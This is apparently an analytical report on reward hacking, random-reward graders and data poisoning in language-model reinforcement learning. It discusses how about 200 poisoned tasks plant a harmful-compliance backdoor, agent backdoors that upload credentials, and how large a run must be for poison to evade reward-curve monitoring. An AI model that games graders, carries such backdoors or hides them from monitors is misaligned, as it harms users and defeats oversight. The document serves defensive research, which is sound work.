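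That check would expose the loophole, but not everything the model had learned from using it. Wong and colleagues cite a study from Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that models that learn to exploit graders can also become misaligned in other ways. The reward curve would look the same for such a model as for one that had learned only a programming trick, because the grader rewards only the trick.

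### How well an automatic detector does

Shihab and colleagues also tried to detect reward hacking automatically, using a combination of six detectors. One targets proxy gaming, where an agent improves a stand-in for the goal without getting closer to the goal. It tracks the correlation between the reward and a separate measure of the true objective over windows of 50 time steps, and raises an alarm when the correlation falls more than 0.5 below its expected value.

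The study covered 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five training algorithms. Three experts labeled 2,156 of them and judged 21.3% to be reward hacking. On the labeled episodes, the proxy-gaming detector had a precision of 78.9% (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 83.4% (the share of real cases it caught). The combined system had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%.

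Those results depend on having a measure of the true objective. A One-Class SVM, a standard method for finding outliers, did worse with only ten statistics of the reward signal, such as its mean, variance and number of sudden jumps. Its precision was 68.7% and its recall was 62.3%, so it missed 38% of the hacking episodes, compared with 18% for the combined system. The lower figures are more relevant to a developer who has only reward curves.

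The precision also depends on how common hacking is. The published figures imply that the combined system raised about 103 false alarms on roughly 1,700 honest episodes, a rate of 6%. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking, the same error rates would give a precision of about 12%, or more than seven false alarms for each correct one. Shihab and colleagues also chose their alarm thresholds by cross-validation on the labeled episodes, so the system could perform worse on new data.

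### A grader that flips coins

If a bug makes a grader ignore the answer and accept each rollout with probability one half, the average reward stays near 50% throughout training. The curve is also smoother than one for correctly graded tasks, because random rewards on the same task are no more alike than those on different tasks. With 2,048 rollouts per step, the standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for correct grading when rewards on the same task have a correlation of 0.5.

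A flat curve at 50% could also mean that the model has stopped improving. The pass rates of individual tasks help to tell the two explanations apart. If the grader passes each of a task's eight rollouts with 50% probability at random, these pass rates have a standard deviation of √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. With a real grader, differences in task difficulty add to the spread. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.38.

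This test needs very little data. If coin flips scored a sample of 20 tasks, the measured standard deviation would typically be within about 0.03 of 0.18, and a value of 0.38 would be roughly seven times that far away. The share of tasks on which all rollouts get the same score also helps show whether a grader is random. Eight coin flips all agree only about once in 128 tries, whereas late in the *Composition-RL* run the model passed every rollout or failed every rollout on about 80% of its tasks.

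Some routine quality checks would favor tasks scored by the random grader. Their pass rate of about 50% is well within the limits that Barber and Denain's interviewees described. A filter that removes groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails would keep almost all of these tasks. As the model mastered the correctly graded tasks, the filter would remove them, and the randomly graded tasks would make up a growing share of the batch.

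The spread test can raise a false alarm. Tasks that a program generates from one template may be about equally hard, and a correct grader would then produce a spread close to 0.18. The test can also miss a grader that is only partly random. If the grader flips a coin for half the rollouts and scores the rest correctly, the standard deviation in the example above is about 0.24, which could also come from correctly graded tasks of similar difficulty. With this grader, a real improvement from 30% to 60% would appear on the curve as a rise from 40% to 55%.

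Grading the same answer several times shows more directly whether a grader is random. A grader that flips a coin would give one answer ten identical verdicts only once in 512 attempts. Reflection looked for this consistency when it required the same reward for the same answer.

### What models learn from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that some models improve at maths even when a grader assigns their rewards at random. The effect was clear in Qwen2.5-Math and less consistent in other model families.

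*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed up this finding with several hundred training runs, mostly on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers also released checkpoints from earlier in its training. At each of 500 steps, the model attempted one arithmetic word problem four times, and a fair coin decided the reward for each attempt. The researchers measured accuracy separately on 200 problems kept out of training.

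One checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy was trained on random rewards with eight different seeds. Four of the resulting models scored between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four scored 17.5%, 16%, 5% and 2.5%. The expected reward was 50% at every step of every run, so the reward curves did not show which models had improved and which had almost stopped solving problems.

Mao and colleagues then took a later checkpoint, with a starting accuracy of 20.5%, and varied the training prompts. Four of the five kinds of prompt still told the model to solve a maths problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The fifth consisted only of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

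| Training prompt | Seeds | Average final accuracy | Highest final accuracy | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Arithmetic problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Exam questions from other subjects, with the maths instruction | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
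| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rose sharply in a few runs and collapsed in others when the random tokens were inside the maths instruction, but it stayed between 14.5% and 23% with random tokens alone. Across the first 13 seeds of each condition, accuracy changed by an average of 12.6 points in either direction with the instruction and 1.2 points without it. Training changed the weights in both conditions, and by one measure it changed them slightly more without the instruction. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eight seeds per condition.

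The averages in the table also show that random rewards do not reliably improve a model. Training with them on ordinary arithmetic problems lowered accuracy on average, and nearly half of those runs ended at 5% or below.

### Why random rewards change anything

Suppose a random grader gives four rollouts rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite rewards were equally likely and would have reversed every sign, so the updates cancel out when averaged over all possible rewards. But each training step uses only one set of rewards, so each update still changes the model, and over 500 steps these changes can add up to a large one.

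The prompt and the model influence which changes are likely. For G rollouts per task, Mao and colleagues show that the covariance of the random updates, which describes their size and typical directions, is

(1 − 2^(1 − G))/G × F

The factor 1 − 2^(1 − G) is the chance that the G coin flips are not all equal. F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of the model's answers to that prompt. Nothing in the formula depends on which answers are correct. A prompt that asks for worked maths solutions produces rollouts that contain them, so the random pushes act on the way the model does maths. (The formula describes the raw updates, which the optimizer then rescales.)

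Researchers disagree about why this sometimes helps. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits the incentive to change a token's probability in a single update. Mao and colleagues saw gains even in a set of 55 runs where clipping never took effect. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues argue that models had memorized benchmark answers and that training brought these back. Memorization can't easily explain gains on newly generated problems, although the later OLMo-2 checkpoints had already been trained on similar arithmetic problems.

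Another experiment kept the rewards the same while changing the model. Mao and colleagues saved a set of rollouts, assigned random rewards to them, and trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same rollouts and rewards, so both runs had identical reward curves. They did this 16 times. When the rollouts came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Their highest final scores were 57% and 14%.

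This limit is stricter than the one in case B, where 49 million rollouts would have revealed the shift. If a grader's coin flips are independent of the answers, the logged rewards follow the same distribution whether the model ends at 77.5% or 2.5%, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two outcomes, however many rollouts the developer logs. The developer can tell from the spread between tasks that the grader is broken, but would still have to test the model or return to a checkpoint from before the faulty environment entered the run.

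Even a test of the intended skill can leave it unclear what training changed. In the main series of OLMo-2 arithmetic runs, 15 of the random-reward runs ended above 50% accuracy under scoring that accepted a correct number almost anywhere in the response. When Mao and colleagues required the number on its own marked line, as the prompt had asked, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero.

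## A backdoor planted through 200 maths, science or code tasks

The loophole and the coin-flipping grader were both faults in the scoring, but Guo and colleagues left the grader alone and changed only some of the tasks. Their models learned a backdoor while the overall reward curve looked normal. The experiment resembles case A because about 2% of the tasks were poisoned and the planted behavior could earn as much as a correct answer, so it gives us a real example to compare with the arithmetic.

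### What the poisoned tasks rewarded

Older methods train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and an attacker can corrupt those preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO with rule-based rewards, where an automatic grader scores the answers, as essentially robust to this kind of attack because no outside preference labels enter the training. However, a developer who buys tasks still lets outside text into the run.

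On the poisoned tasks, a rollout that complied with a harmful request could then earn the reward by answering correctly, while a rollout that refused earned nothing. The grader checked only the answer, as it did on every other task, and neither rewarded nor penalised harmful text. With an ordinary pass/fail grader, a refusal's reward is 0, and its advantage is negative when other rollouts in the group pass. Guo and colleagues describe the reward itself as negative.

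This works only if the model already complies with harmful requests occasionally, because training can only reinforce behavior that appears in a rollout. Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes harmful answers rare, but that they still appear with enough sampling.

The clean training sets contained about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming problems. The researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to each, which made up 2.4% of the resulting maths set, 1.5% of the science set and 2.0% of the programming set. Their abstract puts the share at less than 2%, which the maths set exceeds. They trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Each model went through the data five times, with eight rollouts per task and a batch size of 256.

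If the batch size counts tasks, a maths run has about 160 steps and 328,000 rollouts. An average step then includes six poisoned tasks, which supply about 50 of its 2,048 rollouts.

### Results for two models

Guo and colleagues compared models trained on clean tasks alone with models trained on the mixture. They measured the attack success rate on three public collections of harmful requests, with the trigger added. The score for safety without the trigger combines a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests with a test of whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. They measured task accuracy on standard maths, science or programming benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

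| Model | Tasks | Attack success, clean | Attack success, mixed | Safety, clean | Safety, mixed | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 15.6 | 67.1 | 33.5 | 33.2 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science | 15.5 | 61.9 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 15.2 | 64.3 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama3-8B | Maths | 10.7 | 75.7 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
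| Llama3-8B | Science | 11.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Code | 11.4 | 76.3 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 32.4 | 33.2 |

The poison raised attack success by 46 to 65 points and changed every other score by less than one point. A buyer who checked only for improvement in maths would not have noticed it. Qwen2.5-7B solved 61.1% of the maths benchmark problems before training, 64.7% after clean training and 65.0% after mixed training. Clean training also affected safety more than the poison did. Llama3-8B's safety score fell from 27.6 to 22.6 after training on clean maths tasks, and the poison lowered it by another half point.

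The attack success rates are higher than the chance that a single answer is harmful, because Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. They also plotted how often each request produced harmful answers. With the trigger, the average rose from 7% before training to 35% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 13% to 43% for Llama3-8B. Without the trigger, it changed little, from 5% to 4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 14% for Llama3-8B.

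Some of the rise also seems to come from the trigger text alone. The main results give Qwen2.5-7B an attack success rate of 13.9% before training, which matches its average on the three collections without the trigger. With the trigger, the untrained model averaged about 23%. Training therefore raised the rate by over 40 points, which is still a large effect. It is less clear where the abstract's figure of a 73% average loss of safety comes from. Across all fifteen mixed runs, attack success averages 69%, about 55 points above the average before training.

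The backdoor's effect also extended well beyond the requests used in training. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with software tools, the harmful rate rose from 17.0% to 68.5%. On RedCode-G, which tests whether a model will write malicious code, the rate rose from 26.2% to 95.2%.

Routine testing after training would be less likely to expose this backdoor than one planted by supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on 200 examples of harmful requests and answers. That model's safety score without the trigger fell from 33.6 to 25.5, and its average on general benchmarks fell from 45.6 to 42.7, drops that a standard test could pick up. The model that learned its backdoor through reinforcement learning scored 32.1 on safety and 45.5 on the general benchmarks. Four published defenses, including two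 designed to remove or block backdoors, lowered its attack success by only about 10 points on average, so a buyer who missed the poison during training could not count on a general-purpose fix to remove it later.

### Two curves that look alike

Guo and colleagues plotted average reward and entropy over 100 training steps for clean and mixed training. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it usually falls as the model settles on particular ways of answering. They report "no significant deviations" in either measure and conclude that the poison left standard training performance intact. They give no test statistic, error bar or estimate of how large a deviation they could have found, so "significant" here describes how the curves look.

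The largest difference the poison could have made is easy to bound. If the poison leaves performance on the clean tasks unchanged, the mixed curve differs from the clean one by

gap = f × (pass rate on poisoned tasks − pass rate on clean tasks)

Suppose clean tasks pass 60% of the time late in training and every poisoned rollout passes. With f at 2.4%, the gap in average reward is 0.024 × 40, or about 1 percentage point. If 90% of the poisoned rollouts pass, the gap is 0.7 points. The vertical axis of the reward plot is marked from 0.3 to 0.6, so 1 point is a thirtieth of the marked range.

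At a single step of 2,048 rollouts, the difference between two such curves has a standard error of 1.6 points if the rollouts are independent and 3.3 points if rewards for the same task have a correlation of 0.5. This noise would hide the gap at a single step even after the backdoor had taken over every poisoned task.

Smoothing would reduce that noise, but not the variation between runs. With one clean and one mixed run, the minimum detectable shift is about 4 times the between-run spread (2.8 × √2). Even at a spread of 0.4 points, near the low end of what researchers found in repeated runs, the shift would have to be 1.6 points, and the poison could hardly have produced a gap that large late in the run. We would expect similar curves whether the poison moved the average reward by 1 point or not at all, so their similarity is weak evidence that it left no trace in the reward.

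In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their paper, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) answered yes when asked whether they reported statistics such as error bars and made clear whether a result comes from a single run. They refer readers to the appendix on experimental setup, which describes eight samples per test question but no repeated training runs. Eight answers from one trained model can't show how much the results would differ after a second training run.

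### Comparison with case A

In case A, the poison moved the average reward by 1.4 points. Guo and colleagues do not report how often rollouts on the poisoned tasks passed, so the harmful rates from their tests are a rough substitute. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate rose by 28 points, from 7% to 35%. Taking 2.4% of that rise gives an estimated shift in average reward of about 0.7 points, half the size of case A's.

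Detecting a shift of that size against a known baseline takes about 42,000 independent rollouts, or 190,000 if rewards for the same task have a correlation of 0.5. Fewer would be enough if uptake was higher in training than in the tests. The maths run produced 328,000 rollouts, enough for someone who knew what the average reward should have been to detect the poison, but a buyer wouldn't know that average.

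The published results cover five models and three kinds of task, which gives fifteen pairs of clean and mixed training runs. The mixed run had higher task accuracy in ten pairs and lower in five, with an average difference of +0.2 points. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the average has a standard error of about 0.13 points if the pairs are independent. These results are consistent with no effect on accuracy and make an average loss of even half a point unlikely.

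The safety scores, however, were lower for the mixed run in fourteen of the fifteen pairs tested without the trigger, by 0.2 points on average. If higher and lower were equally likely, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about once in a thousand times. The pairs aren't fully independent, because each model appears in three of them, so the true probability is higher. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of training data, not to the poison. But clean training lowered the score by 1.9 points on average, so about 2% more data would account for roughly 0.04 of the 0.2 points.

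The backdoor may therefore have left a small trace in ordinary safety tests. Two runs can easily differ by 0.2 points by chance, so a buyer could not detect the trace from a single pair and would have to train many clean twins. Together, the fifteen pairs still weaken the claim that the poisoned models are indistinguishable from clean ones when the trigger is absent.

### Falling reward spread on the poisoned tasks

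In Guo and colleagues' experiment, one curve did change as the backdoor spread. The standard deviation of the reward on the poisoned tasks alone fell during training while the rate of harmful answers rose.

This follows because the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts pass, and shrinks to 0.3 at a 90% pass rate and 0.1 at 99%. As more rollouts on a poisoned task comply and collect the reward, refusals become rare and the rewards become more alike.

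The standard deviation also limits how much the model can learn from a task. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for pass/fail rewards in recent versions of GRPO, the size of a task's contribution to the update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its group of rewards. This limit is highest when half the attempts pass. The updates that teach the backdoor therefore shrink as the model learns it, just as they do for an ordinary maths problem.

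The values in the plot suggest that many groups were already unanimous. The plot's axis is marked from 0.05 to 0.20. If the rewards are 0 or 1, a group of eight that isn't unanimous has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, the value for seven passes and one failure or the reverse. An average of 0.20 across groups therefore requires at least 40% of them to be unanimous, and an average of 0.05 requires at least 85%.

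A falling standard deviation alone doesn't show which way the rewards are converging, since it also falls when every rollout starts to fail. It can also rise before it falls. In case A, where uptake rises from 20% to 90%, the standard deviation would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 by the time uptake reached 50%, then drop to 0.3. Guo and colleagues could interpret the decline because they measured harmful answers separately.

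They could also plot it only because they had a list of the poisoned tasks. Standard training logs combine all tasks. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, lists the average reward and the average standard deviation within groups among the quantities its GRPO trainer records. Neither is broken down by task. In a maths run, a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 on the poisoned tasks would lower the batch average by 0.024 × 0.15, or less than 0.004. If standard deviations differ between groups by about 0.2, the average over 256 groups has a standard error of 0.0125 in each step, more than three times the effect.

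An engineer who did notice a decline in the batch average of within-group standard deviation would probably think it was normal. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide to training logs for image-generating models, describes such a decline as an early warning of saturation, in which the rewards within groups become uniform. On clean tasks this is usually the right explanation. In *LIMR* (2025), researchers trained a model on 1,389 selected maths problems, and its average reward approached 1.0. When nearly every rollout passes, the standard deviation must be close to zero.

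If a monitor plotted the standard deviation for every task to look for ones where it falls, five passes through the data would give each task's curve only five points, each based on eight rollouts. Many of those points would be zero because, as Gupta and Joshi note, groups in which every response has the same reward are common even with a correct grader. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that in GRPO training with eight rollouts per task, easy tasks had a mixture of rewards on an average of 5.26 steps per run, and the hardest ones on 2.14.

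Pooling the 200 poisoned tasks solves this problem, because one pass through the data gives 1,600 rollouts instead of eight. But it requires knowing which tasks are poisoned. Ranking all 8,200 maths tasks by how far their standard deviation had fallen would mix the poisoned tasks with clean ones the model had mastered.

An engineer who already suspects a group of odd-looking tasks can therefore use the falling standard deviation to check whether the model is converging on a common response to them, but has to identify the group some other way.

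### Reading the tasks

A buyer can run a much easier check by reading the task prompts before training starts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their method needs lengthy instructions in the prompts of the poisoned tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning can plant a backdoor with a short trigger. The length makes these tasks easier to find for someone looking for them, even if the attacker disguises the style.

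Reading a random sample of the tasks would probably have exposed the poisoning. Someone who read 200 random tasks from the mixed maths set would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned task. The chance was 95% in the science set, where the poisoned share was smaller. A harmful request and a long set of instructions have no obvious place in a maths problem, so a reader who saw them there would have had good reason to ask the supplier about them.

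A judge model like those Reflection used on its software tasks could check every task for instructions unrelated to the problem, or for requests that a safety-trained model ought to refuse. An ordinary content filter run on the training rollouts might also catch the backdoor while the reward curve still looked normal, because a model learning it writes harmful text when it should be practising maths.

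Guo and colleagues tested defenses on the finished model but not filters on the training data, so their experiment doesn't show how well such checks would work. An attacker who expected a filter would also try to get past it. They planted only one kind of backdoor, a general willingness to answer harmful requests, and consider the method impractical for tasks such as classifying text or judging its sentiment. A poisoner with a subtler aim might not need such conspicuous tasks. The researchers also found that the number of poisoned tasks could stay at 200 in larger collections, which would make reading tasks at random less effective.

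## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs as training runs grow

Guo and colleagues put the same 200 poisoned tasks into larger collections, and the model still learned the backdoor. If a fixed number of poisoned tasks is always enough, the poison is harder to detect in larger runs, because ten times as many clean tasks would cut the poisoned fraction to a tenth and shrink the shift in average reward with it. But if a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data, the shift stays the same size in larger runs, and the extra rollouts make it easier to measure.

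### Counts in pretraining and fine-tuning

Most of the evidence comes from training stages before reinforcement learning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

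Larger models are normally trained on more text, so the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Across 72 models (24 settings with three seeds each), 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size, while 100 never were. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both models.

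A second experiment varied the share of poisoned data more directly, from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model with data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the share. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples, in addition to enough examples.

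They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where they varied the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the language switch, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. The required number may still grow slightly with dataset size. A formula they fitted to results from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model implies that 50% attack success takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and 20 among 100,000, but they caution that other formulas would fit the same data.

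A more complicated backdoor took more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on conversations in which an agent does software work by issuing commands. In the poisoned conversations, the date was in 2026 and the agent issued an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued this command on at least 90% of triggered requests. They trained 161 models, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations each. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the backdoor, however little clean data was mixed in, and installation became common from about 1,000.

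Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data. Their runs support the first claim better than the second. Runs installed the backdoor more often as the share rose, from none of 18 below 15% to all four above 65%. The rate did dip in the middle, from 22 of 48 runs at shares of 25 to 35% to 6 of 17 at 35 to 45%, but samples that small could easily produce such a dip by chance. The clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 conversations, so 750 poisoned ones always made up at least 19% of the total. These runs can't show whether 1,000 poisoned conversations would still be enough among 100,000.

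Near the threshold, how well the backdoor worked depended largely on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with attack success rates of 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other. Loss measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, and developers watch it during fine-tuning much as they watch reward during reinforcement learning. The run with the weakest backdoor had the highest loss, as expected of a model that had not fully learned the extra command, but a developer with only one run could not have interpreted so small a difference.

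### Backdoors that survive later training

A backdoor planted early in training also has to survive the later stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, some from poisoned documents that described a rule that an agent should download and run a certain script when it sees a rare string of characters. The researchers then trained the model as an agent on clean data only, using supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and finally GRPO.

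They counted how many triggered test prompts made the finished agent issue the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Poisoned share of pretraining data | Poisoned documents | Prompts that produced the command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so even 2,500 documents seem to have left a weak backdoor. If every prompt and attempt were equally likely to produce the command, 1.4% would mean about one attempt in 2,300.

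The two low figures are too noisy to rank. Each comes from a single training run tested on about 1,000 prompts, so they represent roughly 8 and 14 successes. The 20.0% also comes from one seed. Three seeds at that share averaged 10.5%, so the other two averaged about 6%. Every run used the same amount of text, so the number and the share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

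The reinforcement learning in this experiment used clean tasks without the trigger, so the trigger frequency q was zero and, by the formula for the shift in average reward, the backdoor had no effect on the curve. A developer who bought only clean environments could still train a backdoored model and see nothing unusual in its rewards.

### Why reinforcement learning may need a different number

The counts of 250 and 750 may not apply to poisoned environments. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, each poisoned example contains the behavior, so every update on it makes the behavior more likely. A poisoned reinforcement learning task supplies only a prompt and a grader, so the model has to produce the behavior on its own before training can reinforce it.

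The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90. Pallakonda and colleagues followed some of their fine-tuning with GRPO at a learning rate 40 times lower. Their results don't show how many poisoned tasks reinforcement learning needs to create a backdoor, though, because the model already issued the hidden command on more than 99% of triggered requests before GRPO began.

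Guo and colleagues showed with 200 tasks that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough in reinforcement learning, at least for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. An older experiment suggests otherwise.

### Poisoned preferences and a corrupted judge

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied the older kind of reinforcement learning, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of two answers and then scores the language model's outputs. They took a public collection of about 42,500 comparisons, added a trigger to some of the prompts, and reversed the choice in those comparisons so that the more harmful answer was preferred.

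Reversing 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Without the trigger, the 7-billion-parameter reward model still preferred the safer answer about 74% of the time. With the trigger, that figure fell from 73% to 43%. But language models trained on the scores of such lightly poisoned reward models stayed safe. The backdoor appeared in them only when about 5% of the comparisons (over 2,100) were poisoned.

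Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the model is trained on. In one run at a 3% share, the language model trained on the prompts twice, so it processed more poisoned prompts than in a single pass at 5%, yet its backdoor was weaker. But the two runs also used different reward models. The one with 3% poison scored the safer answer higher in 38% of triggered cases, compared with 28% for the one with 5%, so it rewarded harmful answers less consistently. All of the runs drew on the same collection of comparisons, so none kept the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while the clean data grew.

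The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the share of poisoned examples matters, but good evidence that poisoned data can corrupt a grader without teaching the model much. One likely reason is that the poisoner could choose the prompts but not the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

In this setting, the corrupted reward model also produces the scores that the reward curve plots. It gives high scores to harmful answers on triggered prompts, so the average reward rises as the backdoor spreads, just as it would if the model were becoming safer. With 5% of the prompts poisoned, the rise might be large enough to measure, but an engineer would probably mistake it for progress. Rando and Tramèr could see the harm because they scored the finished models' answers with a second reward model, trained on clean comparisons, and removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring.

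A buyer who uses a supplier's grader is in a similar position, because the reward curve plots the supplier's scores. An independent grader would help only if it measured the behavior the poison changed.

### A behavior must appear before training can reward it

Suppose a model shows the planted behavior with probability 0.001 per rollout on a poisoned task. The chance that at least one rollout in a group of eight shows it is

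1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008

or 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, the grader has no example of the behavior to reward. If only rollouts with the behavior can earn anything on that task, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Guo and colleagues' 200 poisoned maths tasks had 40 rollouts each over the whole run, or 8,000 in total. If the probability of the behavior started at 0.001 and never changed, about eight rollouts would show it. Rewarding those few might be enough to start a rise, because each reward makes the behavior slightly more likely to appear again. At a starting probability of 0.00001, there is only about an 8% chance that the behavior appears at all. If it never appears, the reward curve looks clean because the poison has not worked.

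Guo and colleagues' backdoor started far above this level. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered triggered requests harmfully 7% of the time. At that rate, 44% of groups would include at least one harmful answer, although the true share depends on how much the rate varied between requests. A rollout also had to solve the maths problem to earn the reward.

At the other extreme, the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned on clean conversations never produced the upload command in *SilentCall* in 12,000 attempts, even with settings that made their output unusually random. That puts the probability below about 0.025%, and it is probably far lower because the command includes one particular storage address. Reinforcement learning alone could hardly teach such a command from scratch. It can much more easily reinforce something the model already does sometimes, such as complying with a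 bad request, using a favorite word or flattering the user.

For a 95% chance that the behavior appears at least once, a run needs about 3/h₀ poisoned rollouts, where h₀ is the behavior's starting probability. This minimum does not depend directly on the share of rollouts that are poisoned.

The number of poisoned tasks a backdoor needs could still grow with the run, for two reasons. If a developer adds training steps, more clean updates fall between one rewarded example of the backdoor behavior and the next, and these could weaken the behavior before it becomes common. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, further training on clean data slowly reduced attack success. If the developer uses larger batches, each poisoned rollout contributes less to the average update. None of these experiments measured how fast the required number grows in a large reinforcement learning run.

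### How much extra reward a large run can hide

There is also an upper limit, above which the poison becomes visible. Let K be the number of poisoned rollouts that contain the trigger. Together they add an extra reward of

K × b × (final uptake − initial uptake)

to the run's total, where b is the bonus. This is the shift in average reward multiplied by the number of rollouts, n. It counts every poisoned rollout as if the model had already finished learning the behavior, which favors the monitor.

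The total reward also varies by chance. At a 50% pass rate, the standard deviation of one pass/fail reward is 0.5, so the total over n independent rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.5√n. Against a known baseline, the minimum detectable shift is 2.8 standard deviations, so the poison stays below it when its total extra reward is less than

2.8 × 0.5√n = 1.4√n

For a fixed number of poisoned rollouts, the extra reward stays the same while this limit grows with the size of the run. Suppose the 8,000 poisoned rollouts have a bonus of 1 and uptake rises by 0.7, as in case A. They add 5,600 to the total reward. The limit, 1.4√n, exceeds 5,600 when n is above 16 million.

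| Rollouts in the run | Poisoned share | Shift in average reward | Shift in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 328,000 | 2.4% | 1.7 points | 19.6 | over 99% |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 0.56 points | 11.2 | over 99% |
| 16 million | 0.05% | 0.035 points | 2.8 | 80% |
| 100 million | 0.008% | 0.006 points | 1.1 | 20% |

The first row uses the size of Guo and colleagues' maths run. At Xiaomi's 25,000 rollouts per step, a run would reach 16 million rollouts after about 640 steps. The Avalon-M1 run had at most 2.9 million, so a monitor with a perfect baseline could have detected this poison in that run.

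If the poison needed a fixed 2.4% share instead, a run 100 times as large would have 100 times the extra reward but only ten times the chance variation, so the extra reward would grow faster than the limit. This test can therefore miss a backdoor in a large enough run if the number of poisoned rollouts the backdoor needs grows more slowly than √n. In Souly and colleagues' fitted formula, that number grows only slightly, far more slowly than √n.

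### When the 16 million would change

The figure of 16 million rollouts depends on several assumptions. If rewards from the same task have a correlation of 0.5, chance variation is larger and 3.6 million rollouts are enough to hide the same poison. If uptake rises by only 0.28, the increase in harmful answers that Guo and colleagues measured, about 2.6 million independent rollouts are enough. If the pass rate is 90%, rewards vary less, so the poison is easier to detect and hiding it takes about 44 million rollouts.

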